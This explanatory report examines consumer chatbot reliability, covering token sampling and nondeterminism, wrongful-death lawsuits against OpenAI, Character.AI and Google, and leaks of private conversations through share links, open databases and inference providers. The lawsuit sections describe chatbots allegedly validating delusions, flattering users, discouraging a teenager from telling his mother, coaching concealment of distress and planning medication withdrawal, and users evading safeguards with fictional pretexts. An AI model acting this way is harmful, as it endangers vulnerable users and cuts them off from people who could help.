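# How reliable are consumer AI systems? Evidence on privacy violations, emotional harm and encouragement of harmful acts

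## What reliability means for a chatbot used by the public

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are statistical models that generate text. People ask them about recipes, homework and tax forms, and also about illness, debt, quarrels and suicidal thoughts. These chatbots are consumer-facing applications, which means that members of the public use them directly and no expert checks each answer.

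A public chatbot's reliability is how consistently it behaves acceptably across users, wordings and long use, rather than how well it behaves on average. Most conversations end without trouble, but chatbots have sometimes disclosed private information, worsened a person's distress or encouraged a dangerous act. Companies, researchers and bereaved families disagree about how often this happens, to whom, and how much of the harm the chatbot caused. Judging their claims requires knowing how a reply is produced, because the language model is only one of several parts that shape it, and the user sees few of the others.

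### How a chatbot produces a reply

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on vast amounts of text, from which it picks up statistical patterns. *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) explains for lay readers that the model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, based on the text so far. The software picks one, appends it and repeats these steps until a special stop token ends the reply.

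After this stage, a model continues text well but converses badly, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people label which answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers use its scores to reward or penalise the first model's answers. In safety training, developers similarly reward the model for declining dangerous requests and for steering people in crisis towards help. These methods make bad answers less likely but don't rule them out. Training on human preferences can also reward flattery, because people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one. Wang and Kantarcioglu trace sycophancy to this further training. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest.

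A chatbot's model receives much more than the user's latest message. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, lists the parts of a conversation as system messages from OpenAI, developer messages from the application's builder, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the output of tools such as a web browser. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's. A few "root" rules, including the ban on encouraging self-harm, override all of these messages. Users typically see only their own messages and the model's replies, but a standing instruction they never see can make the same model a maths tutor in one app and a flirtatious companion in another.

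The model also receives earlier messages in the conversation, so each answer depends on them too. When a ChatGPT conversation is too long for the model to process, ChatGPT prioritises the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what has been left out. Safety training also has less effect in long conversations, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. For example, ChatGPT may correctly name a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

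The model also receives memory, which is information about a user that the product stores and supplies in later conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers that people encounter along with the model. The company has added other layers. It announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, so a different model may take over when a user expresses distress. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", extra context meant to help the model notice signs of risk spread across many messages.

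Products can also have filters around the model. A typical filter is a separate classifier that scores the incoming message or the drafted reply, and blocks it or substitutes a standard text if the score passes a threshold. A small change in wording can move a message across that threshold in either direction.

Chance enters when the software picks a token. The model gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

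p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is a setting called temperature. A token that is a hundred times less likely than the most likely one at T = 1 is ten thousand times less likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so the output should be the same every time.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, the setting that should make its output repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which engineers sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After differences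 like this, the rest of the text diverged too. The cause was the load on the server, which processes many people's requests in batches. The size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. When the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the system ran more slowly. The difference over Feynman's birthplace was harmless, but the experiment shows that the answer a user gets can depend on how many other people are using the system at the time.

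The message "I can't do this any more" could mean almost anything at the start of a new chat. After forty messages about a thesis, it probably refers to the thesis. If a stored note mentions an earlier suicide attempt, the message calls for a different answer, but the model lacks that context if the note is missing or the start of the chat has been lost. Even with identical inputs, random sampling can give two people different replies and lead their conversations in different directions.

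### Reliability, capability, security and safety

Suppose that a chatbot answers 99 of 100 distressed users well and agrees with the hundredth that nobody would miss him.

The 99 good answers show that the system is capable of the task, but they are much weaker evidence that it is reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as independent of capability and divides it into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. A modest system can therefore be more reliable within a narrow range of tasks than a very capable one.

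The figure of 99 in 100 also fits two different products, which would need different fixes. One gives every distressed user a 1% chance of a bad answer each time. Someone who turns to it on fifty occasions has a chance of 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%, of getting at least one bad answer, if the occasions are independent. The other product fails only when a person hints at suicidal thoughts instead of naming them, which one user in a hundred does. Most people could use it for years and see nothing wrong, while that one user would get a bad answer every time.

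Security is a system's resistance to people who try to make it misbehave. Rabanser and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and study "natural variation and incidental faults", which include the hundredth user's case because he wrote in good faith. The distinction is harder to draw in consumer products. A distressed teenager is not an attacker but may use an attacker's technique, such as saying that a question about self-harm is for a short story.

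Safety, in the narrow engineering sense, concerns how bad the consequences of failure are. Rabanser and colleagues compute risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity, where a minor violation weighs 0.25 and a grave one 1. A product that fails once in 100 conversations has a risk of 0.0025 if its failures are minor and 0.01 if they are grave. Their safety score subtracts risk from 1, giving 0.9975 and 0.99, which look almost alike. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging hides rare, grave failures, and they treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

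Engineers would not accept "it answered 99 of 100 people well" as a reliability claim. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), such a claim needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions. The figure alone does not specify what counted as answering well, who the hundred people were, how long they had been talking or which version of the product they used. A reliability claim also has to specify the product as well as the model. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly documented incidents and concluded that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how a company deploys it. The incidents involved systems with varying freedom to act for their users, and incident reports cannot supply failure rates, but the conclusion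 also applies to a chatbot with its own instructions, memory and filters.

### Three kinds of harm

Three kinds of harm count as failures here: violation of privacy, emotional harm and encouragement of harmful acts.

A chatbot, or the product around it, violates privacy when it passes personal information to a person or into a setting where it does not belong. An assistant would do this by mentioning the diagnosis of a user's friend in an email to the friend's employer. Sending the same sentence to the friend's doctor might be proper, because, according to the theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Handling personal data is therefore not always a privacy violation. In one example from OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names and phone numbers.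 OpenAI considers it an error for the assistant to refuse.

A chatbot causes emotional harm when it deepens a user's distress, strengthens a delusion, or leads the user to depend on it instead of other people. OpenAI gives the example of a user who believes that television newscasters can read his thoughts and asks why they are targeting him. The worst sample answer confirms his belief and adds claims about hidden microphones and satellites. Another answer explores the idea calmly but overlooks his distress, and OpenAI classes it as a minor issue. Because these failures vary in severity, they are harder to count than leaked phone numbers.

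Encouragement means an answer that endorses, urges or romanticises a harmful act. It differs from assisting with the act and from failing to respond to a warning sign. Imagine a user who writes that he has had eight beers and is about to drive home:

- A chatbot that replies "You've driven that road a thousand times, you'll be fine" encourages him.
- One that suggests a route without police checks assists him.
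- One that he asks for the nearest petrol station, and that gives the address without a word about the beer, fails to respond.

The rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* that a model must not "encourage or enable self-harm" covers the first two, and its examples also cover the third. In one example, a user who has lost his job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope, and the faulty reply offers sympathy and directs him to a hardware store. Real answers often mix the categories. In another example, a user has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants to fly to Iceland tomorrow, and the faulty reply both cheers him on and lists cheap flights.

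A filter built to catch dangerous instructions may let through a reply that warmly approves of a harmful act, because the reply contains no instructions. Counting refused requests misses harmful replies to users who requested nothing harmful. OpenAI has acknowledged that its 4o model sometimes fell short in recognising signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these instances rare but gave no figure in that statement.

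### Why a standard is hard to set

Chatbot conversations have no equivalent of the specifications and numerical targets used to judge the reliability of other products. A car brake has one job, a known range of loads and a test that shows whether it did the job. A drug has a dose, an approved use and a list of people who should not take it. Regulators can then set numerical targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

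Nobody can list everything people will use a chatbot for. OpenAI concedes that many rare situations appear only when a model is used at scale, and that no training process can cover them all. It adds that the model can rely only on what appears in the current interaction, which rarely includes the user's full situation.

Users also differ in how easily an answer can hurt them. A joke about skipping meals that is trivial to one reader is dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A drug's label can warn pregnant women not to take it, but a chatbot usually cannot identify who is typing. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets separate principles for users aged 13 to 17 and describes a model that estimates age, with the teenage rules applied by default in doubtful cases. Age is probably easier to handle this way than vulnerabilities that no account setting records,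 such as a bereavement or the onset of mania.

Companies change the models behind their chatbots, often without users noticing. In an addendum to the safety report on its GPT-5 model, OpenAI compared the version of ChatGPT's default model from 15 August 2025 with the one that replaced it on 3 October. The share of answers that complied with company policy rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental-health test, and from 87.4% to 93.3% on a test concerning users who express an intention to harm themselves. AI models graded the answers, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so they are not the odds an ordinary user faces. They do suggest how quickly a finding about "ChatGPT" can go out of date. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, introduced in September 2026, brings further gains in cases where danger emerges from context and in applying limits for users under 18.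 Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence about a system expires when the model, its data or its tools change. Even for the current version, a test that finds no failures is not conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". This caution concerns tests of whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended, but the same logic applies to tests with distressed users.

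Finally, there is no agreed acceptable failure rate, and Pan and colleagues name the lack of an agreed definition of failure as a challenge for the whole field. Setting a rate is hard partly because a chatbot can be too cautious as well as too permissive. A chatbot that answered every sad message with a hotline number would seldom encourage harmful acts, but it would fail the many people who wanted to talk about a bad week. Deciding how many unneeded warnings to accept to avoid one missed crisis is a value judgment. The answer also depends on whether the user could otherwise turn to a therapist or a good friend, or would have nobody.

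## Lawsuits and death reports: what the cases show

Outsiders know about many chatbot failures only because bereaved families went to court. Their complaints quote private conversations and include details that test scores leave out. But a complaint is one side's account, and the company may describe the same conversations very differently. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit before either side has presented evidence, the judge assumes that the family's factual claims are true and decides whether they would support a legal case, so letting the suit go ahead is not a finding that the chatbot harmed anyone.

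### Encouragement alongside crisis referrals

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, aged 16. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), describes the case as the first wrongful-death suit against the company. According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. His parents allege that it encouraged him to think positively at first, but from January 2025 gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a protection that would have ended such conversations automatically, and that nobody acted when its monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages.

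The parents filed his chat logs as evidence. In the messages they quote, ChatGPT discourages him from telling his mother about his thoughts, suggests that it understands him better than his family does, and helps him draft a farewell note. In other messages it advises him to seek medical help.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or to people he trusted more than 100 times. It also says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he found information elsewhere, including on another AI platform, and that he got past warnings by giving harmless reasons, such as that he was inventing a character. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, the company blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT in its filing.

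Both accounts can be true, because an AI system can give someone a helpline number one day and a reason to keep quiet the next. The helpline number does not undo the later message.

Two later suits make similar allegations about the deaths of adults, whom protections for minors would not have covered. In January 2026 the mother of Austin Gordon sued OpenAI, calling its product "inherently dangerous". Gordon, who was 40, had died by suicide the previous November after long, emotional conversations with ChatGPT. In June a Canadian mother named Carrier sued over the suicide of her 24-year-old daughter, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*).

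Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for nearly three years to ask about homework, cameras and hiking routes. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives his parents' account of what followed. In January 2026 he became interested in Stoic philosophy and first asked the chatbot whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents allege that over the next three months it steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. They sued in October, alleging that OpenAI could have flagged the conversations or restricted his use but did neither.

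### A companion that stayed in character

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to chatbots that play invented or borrowed characters. Megan Garcia sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February. She alleges that he formed a romantic and sexual attachment to one of the characters and withdrew from other people. Her complaint describes final exchanges in which the chatbot went on playing a lover after he had written about suicide. Users of such an app normally want the chatbot to stay in character, but doing so can be a serious failure when a user is suicidal.

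The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Florida, to dismiss the suit. They argued that Character.AI was a service rather than a product, and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The first argument matters because products are subject to strict liability, under which an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

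Conway let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. She treated the app as a product because the complaint traced the harm to alleged design defects (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026). This applies only to claims about defects in the app, not to claims about the ideas or expressions in it, a limit the law firm Morrison Foerster quotes in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. A missing age check would count as a defect, while an opinion about death would count as an idea or expression. Many of the alleged failures are harder to classify because a language model's sentences are themselves the result of how its developers built it.

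Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that helped bring the suit, stresses that she kept Google and both founders in the case. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app contributed to Sewell's death.

### A delusion aimed at another person

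In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in the Connecticut home they shared. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The estate's central allegation is that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

Soelberg had posted many of his chats online, so journalists could examine them months before the estate's lawyers chose what to quote. ChatGPT assured him he was not delusional. It accepted his claim that his mother had tried to poison him, and when he asked it to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it said symbols on the receipt were connected to her and a demon. These replies match the worst sample answer on delusions in OpenAI's rulebook. Adams was not the user, so she could not have noticed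 the change in tone or closed the app.

Soelberg's estate brought a second suit in federal court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should give way to the state case because the two were so similar. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026 and let both continue, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. One of his reasons, reported by the Daily Journal, was that a claim of failure to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and a company may know different things about self-harm and harm to others. The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

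### An alert from other software, and a medication plan

A 13-year-old in North Carolina, called Emma in the court papers, began using Google's Gemini heavily in December 2025 on her school laptop. Her parents sued Google on 2 November 2026. Their complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026), alleges that by March she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with the chatbot. They allege that it convinced her she had serious psychological disorders, answered questions about ways to end her life, and coached her to hide her distress from family and friends. She also used it while writing a plan for her own funeral.

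On 17 March, monitoring software at the school flagged the funeral document and alerted staff. Her father intervened while she was writing a suicide note. Her parents allege that no Google product ever raised an alert. If they are right, the school's software detected from one document a danger that Google's systems had not reported after months of messages. The comparison makes the monitoring software look somewhat better than it is, because false alarms from such programs do not end up in lawsuits.

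A Google spokesperson said the company was reviewing the claims and had worked with medical professionals and academic experts on features that help young people find support. CNA's *Google faces claims student used AI chat on US school laptop* adds that Google moved the suit to federal court within two days. The same week, Google said it would switch Gemini off by default for school students' accounts.

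Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had lived with epilepsy for more than a decade and worried that her medicine was affecting her speech in job interviews. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes the complaint that her parents filed in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then drew up a plan to stop the medicine altogether in about 25 days, advised her to conceal the change before an appointment, and dismissed her worsening symptoms. She died in February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT should not replace professional care and that newer models were better at recognising urgent situations. Nothing in this account suggests that Wan wanted to die, so a filter for suicidal language would not have detected the danger.

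### The state of the litigation in December 2026

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California. Fortune (2025) reported that seven were filed on one day in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed in early 2026 to coordinate 12 suits, so that one judge could handle their shared questions before trial. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight suits that the original motion covered. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and three concern people who survived. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, which therefore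 seems too broad.

By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), which still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question. OpenAI's filings call it a software-based service, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Conway's ruling in Florida does not bind a California judge, and the earlier social media decisions that National Law Review cites differ. In 2023 one California court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court examined each disputed function of several platforms separately.

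Families have sued OpenAI over the 2025 Florida State University shooting, whose suspect had consulted ChatGPT. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in October to dismiss three of those suits. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

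Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. In September the state asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside supervision. The court had not ruled by November, according to Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. OpenAI replied that it would work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry.

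Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. This charge depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew, so a state could generally win without proving that a conversation caused any particular death.

### The sequence in the complaints

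Many complaints describe a similar sequence. A person starts by using a chatbot for ordinary tasks, comes to trust it and confides in it. The chatbot at first recommends professional help but later validates what the person says, while the person grows more distant from everyone else. Some cases fit this sequence more closely than others. The entries below are allegations unless they give the company's own count.

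| Case | Early use | Response to signs of danger | Effect on contact with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | Schoolwork | Referrals (over 100 by OpenAI's count) and validation | Discouraged him from telling his mother |
| Garcia | Role-play | Stayed in character | Growing isolation |
| Adams | Videos comparing chatbots | Confirmed her son's delusions | Treated his mother as a threat |
| Emma | Heavy use on a school laptop | Answered questions about suicide | Coached her to hide her distress |
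| Habib | Homework and hobbies | Continued the philosophical discussion | No alert to his parents |
| Wan | General use from 2023 | Recommended supervision, then planned without it | Advised her to conceal the change |

We can learn little from ordinary early use, because most people start that way whether or not they later come to harm. Secrecy is more informative. In the Raine, Emma and Wan cases, the chatbot allegedly helped someone hide a danger from people who could have intervened. Advising concealment removes a safeguard outside the product, which merely sympathising does not.

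The claim that referrals gave way to validation has the weakest support. Wan sent 10,761 messages in September 2025 alone, according to her parents, so a complaint that quoted fifty of them would show fewer than one in two hundred. Fifty messages are enough to prove that bad replies occurred, but lawyers can arrange them to suggest a decline even if good and bad replies were mixed throughout. OpenAI's total of 100 referrals does not show when they occurred. If most came in the early months, the total would support the family's story. Testing this claim would require dating every referral and every validating reply in the full log, then comparing their shares week by week.

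Word counts can also mislead without a baseline. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Mathias Habib's father said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Eudaimonia is a basic term of ancient ethics, usually translated as flourishing or happiness. Any long conversation about the Stoics would probably repeat it, so the count alone can't distinguish manipulation from an ordinary discussion of philosophy.

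The complaints are not independent of one another either. Tech Justice Law helped bring the Garcia suit, the seven suits of November 2025 and the Carrier and Habib suits. The eight states use the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the states' filings. Some of the resemblance between the stories may therefore come from the lawyers who drafted them. Other firms represent the Raines and Emma's parents, but those firms could read earlier complaints.

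Some evidence from outside the plaintiffs' filings supports their claims. Soelberg's posted conversations show the chatbot validating him, and he, not a lawyer, chose which ones to post. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards become less reliable in long exchanges, which could plausibly explain the decline that families describe, but does not show how large the decline was in any of these cases.

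### Whether the chatbots caused the harm

If a chatbot caused a death, the person would probably have lived without those conversations, or with better ones. Nobody can observe that alternative. A case report does not compare the person with someone similar who had the same troubles but did not use a chatbot, so researchers cannot use it to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in that person's life.

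Some of the people in these cases were unwell beforehand. Police reports dating back to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, record Soelberg's alcohol problems and suicide threats. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* states that he has bipolar disorder. Prior illness makes it harder to tell how much harm a chatbot's replies added, but it does not excuse a bad reply, which may do the most damage to someone already ill.

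Loneliness can also lead a person to a chatbot when other people become harder to reach, and from outside this looks much like a chatbot driving those people away. Adam Raine became withdrawn after losing his place on the basketball team and moving to an online school programme because of illness. The quoted messages discouraging him from talking to his mother support his family's interpretation, but they cannot show what he would have told her without them.

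Families often reply that there was no earlier illness. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes Mathias Habib as healthy and cites a police investigation that found no emotional or family cause. His parents say the investigators named his conversations with AI as a contributing factor. The investigation rules out some obvious alternatives, but people can hide suicidal thoughts from those closest to them, and the police also had no case to compare with his.

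The chain of events is easier to trace in Wan's case. Her parents allege that ChatGPT proposed a schedule for reducing her doses and that she reduced them, and the complaint cites a low concentration of the drug after her death. But she had raised the idea of reducing the dose herself, so she might have done so anyway. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which alone does not establish that the reduction was responsible.

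In other suits, it is unclear whether the alleged event happened. Hindustan Times reports that James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder, then dropped the case in April 2026 for lack of evidence.

The cases that reach the public are also a selected sample. Someone has to find the conversations, connect them with the harm and be willing to publish them, and usually a lawyer has to think the case is worth bringing. These records therefore omit deaths after which nobody unlocked the phone, as well as people whom a chatbot helped, for example by persuading them to call a friend.

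The number of suits is weak evidence of whether ChatGPT increases or reduces suicides, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at about 700 million in September 2025, and the world suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 users would die by suicide each year even if the product had no effect on anyone. Many would have used it shortly beforehand simply because it is so common. Deaths that the product prevented would not lead to lawsuits. Thirty-three suits are therefore compatible with the product raising the number of suicides by 1%, or about 630 a year, and with it lowering the number by the same amount.

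### What a single log can establish

An authentic log is enough to prove that a chatbot wrote a particular message, without a comparison group. One harmful reply also refutes any claim that a product's safeguards make such replies impossible. In Raine, OpenAI relies on the conversations too, since its figure of more than 100 referrals counts what ChatGPT told Adam. Those referrals appeared on his screen, but the conversations continued. OpenAI argues in its defence that Adam got past warnings by inventing a character, which would also mean that a distressed 16-year-old could get around the safeguard with a pretext.

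Cases can also show where a product's safeguards failed. The Raines and Wan's parents allege that the model itself gave harmful answers. In another case, OpenAI detected a danger but failed to keep the user off ChatGPT. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), OpenAI's systems flagged the account of the alleged shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for gun violence in June 2025, eight months before the attack. OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened a second one and kept talking to ChatGPT. The company says it learned of this only after the shooting.

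## How private conversations with chatbots became public

The families in those lawsuits chose to publish private conversations. Many other conversations have reached strangers without anyone choosing to publish them, through a share button, a badly secured database or a company between the app and the model. Others have gone to courts under a judge's order or to advertising systems under a company's own rules. None of these disclosures came from a chatbot repeating private information in an answer, which researchers test separately.

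### Share buttons and search engines

When someone shares a chatbot conversation, the product typically copies it to a web page with a random address too long to guess. Anyone who has the address can open the page without a password. Search engines find pages by following links, so if the address appears in a public forum, the conversation can show up in search results.

A website's owner can prevent this with a noindex tag, an instruction in the page's code telling search engines not to list the page. The major search engines follow it, but anyone with the address can still read the page, and a program written to copy pages can copy it despite the tag.

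In July 2026 a Reddit user found that a Google search brought up Claude conversations that people had shared. Dagens PS's *Delade AI-samtal dyker upp i sökmotorer*, a Swedish news report, puts the number in the thousands in its introduction but in the hundreds further down. The conversations contained keys to cryptocurrency wallets, login details, legal discussions and medical information. The shared pages had no noindex tags, so Google and Bing could list any page whose address they found, without anyone breaking into Anthropic's systems.

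Anthropic replied that a shared link reaches search results only if someone posts it where search engines can see it, and that nobody can guess the links. It nevertheless blocked search engines from indexing the pages that Monday. Anthropic described the mechanism correctly but put too much of the responsibility on users. Someone who posts a link to get help with a spreadsheet from a few forum members expects them to read it, but probably doesn't expect the text to come up years later when an employer searches for a name. Under contextual integrity, this matters because the employer's search is a different setting with different norms. The person who posts the link may also be a recipient rather than the user who created it. Anthropic could also have protected every shared page with one line of code.

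OpenAI had withdrawn a similar feature a year earlier. Users could tick a box to make a shared chat discoverable by search engines, so the people affected had, at least formally, agreed. Search engines indexed hundreds of these chats, according to Dagens PS, and a researcher later collected about 100,000 publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI can ask Google to remove a page from its results, but it can't delete copies that other people have saved.

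Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had the same problem on a larger scale. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations.

In 2025, Meta's AI app had a public feed called Discover that showed shared conversations to anyone using the app, often beside the real name and profile picture of the person who had shared them. The feed included people's questions about custody disputes and tax evasion. Many users hadn't understood that tapping a button would publish their conversation.

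The 370,000 indexed Grok pages include conversations that users shared because they wanted an audience, so not all of them became public by accident. Nobody has published the proportion of these users who knew that the share button could make their conversations appear in search results.

### Conversations left in open storage

People can also use a well-known model through another company's app. The app's maker then keeps its own copy of the conversations, which the model developer's security does not protect.

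Early in 2026, outsiders could read about 300 million messages from over 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, one of these apps, according to the security researcher who discovered the problem. The app's maker stored the messages in Firebase, a Google service that many phone apps use as their database. Apps can connect directly to a Firebase database, and rules written by the developer determine which records each user may read. If a rule lets any registered user read everything, anyone who creates an account can read the whole collection. The app still works normally, so neither its users nor a tester grading its answers would notice anything wrong.

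The exposure at 302.ai, a service that sells access to many companies' models, involved 17.6 million files and over 144,000 chat logs. Its size is hard to compare with that of the apparently much larger exposure at Chat & Ask AI because the two were counted in different units. A log can hold one message or several hundred, and a file may contain no conversation.

These totals measure how much an outsider could have read and don't show whether anyone did. The 300 million messages average about 12 for each of the 25 million users, so many people probably tried the app only briefly, while others may have had months of conversation exposed. The totals do give some idea of scale, which the lawsuits could not, because a single wrong setting exposed every user of a product at once, whereas failures in a model's answers usually affect one conversation at a time.

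### Secrets planted along the route to the model

An app that stores its users' messages securely may still send them through several other companies. Some apps use a router such as OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models through one connection. The router passes each request to an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own computers, and the provider may forward it again. Each company that handles the request can read the text. Many offer "zero data retention". *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that this means not routinely storing prompts and responses after processing them.

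From July to November 2026, the security company Dragos tested what happened to text on these routes. Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks* how his team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. Some were keys to an empty account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and others were web addresses that existed nowhere else.

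The team put each secret into only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If anyone later used a key or opened an address, the team knew which request had leaked, by which route and roughly when. To narrow down where the leak had occurred, the team also sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets were later used. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that the team mapped about 2,000 routes and that hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify.

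At least three inference providers showed signs of a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* describes the worst case, in which intruders took about 200 of the fake AWS keys, tried some within hours and then used them for tens of thousands of requests. They searched for stored files and passwords and tried to add their own users to the account. None of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. Customers' real requests passed through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those too, although the experiment could not observe that directly.

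On an inference marketplace, companies compete to supply access to models. Some of these resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into any system. Moore concluded that some resellers had passed prompts to people who then tried the fake credentials.

The most disputed findings concern MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer. Dragos's report did not name the company, but Moore later identified it to Reuters. According to his figures, published by UA.News, the developer's systems opened the secret addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October, and in about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The marked requests may have taken different routes, so their higher figure doesn't show that asking for privacy attracted attention. But a working privacy setting should have brought that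 figure close to zero.

*Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*, the Reuters account in The Standard, reports that an internet connection in Singapore repeatedly opened the addresses two to three days after the team had sent them. This happened when a provider forwarded the request to MiniMax's own cloud, but not when other companies ran MiniMax's models themselves, which suggests that the cause was in MiniMax's servers rather than its models.

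MiniMax said that its security system had collected web links from messages and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had found no evidence that conversations reached outsiders. An automatic scanner would explain why the visits came from one place after a regular delay. But MiniMax also acknowledged storing part of the messages, and a link that opens a private document can itself be a secret. The scanner doesn't explain why one of the links appeared weeks later in a workplace chat channel, where devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax's public statement did not address that incident or the attempts to download private software code mentioned in the requests. Moore could not determine who had made those attempts.

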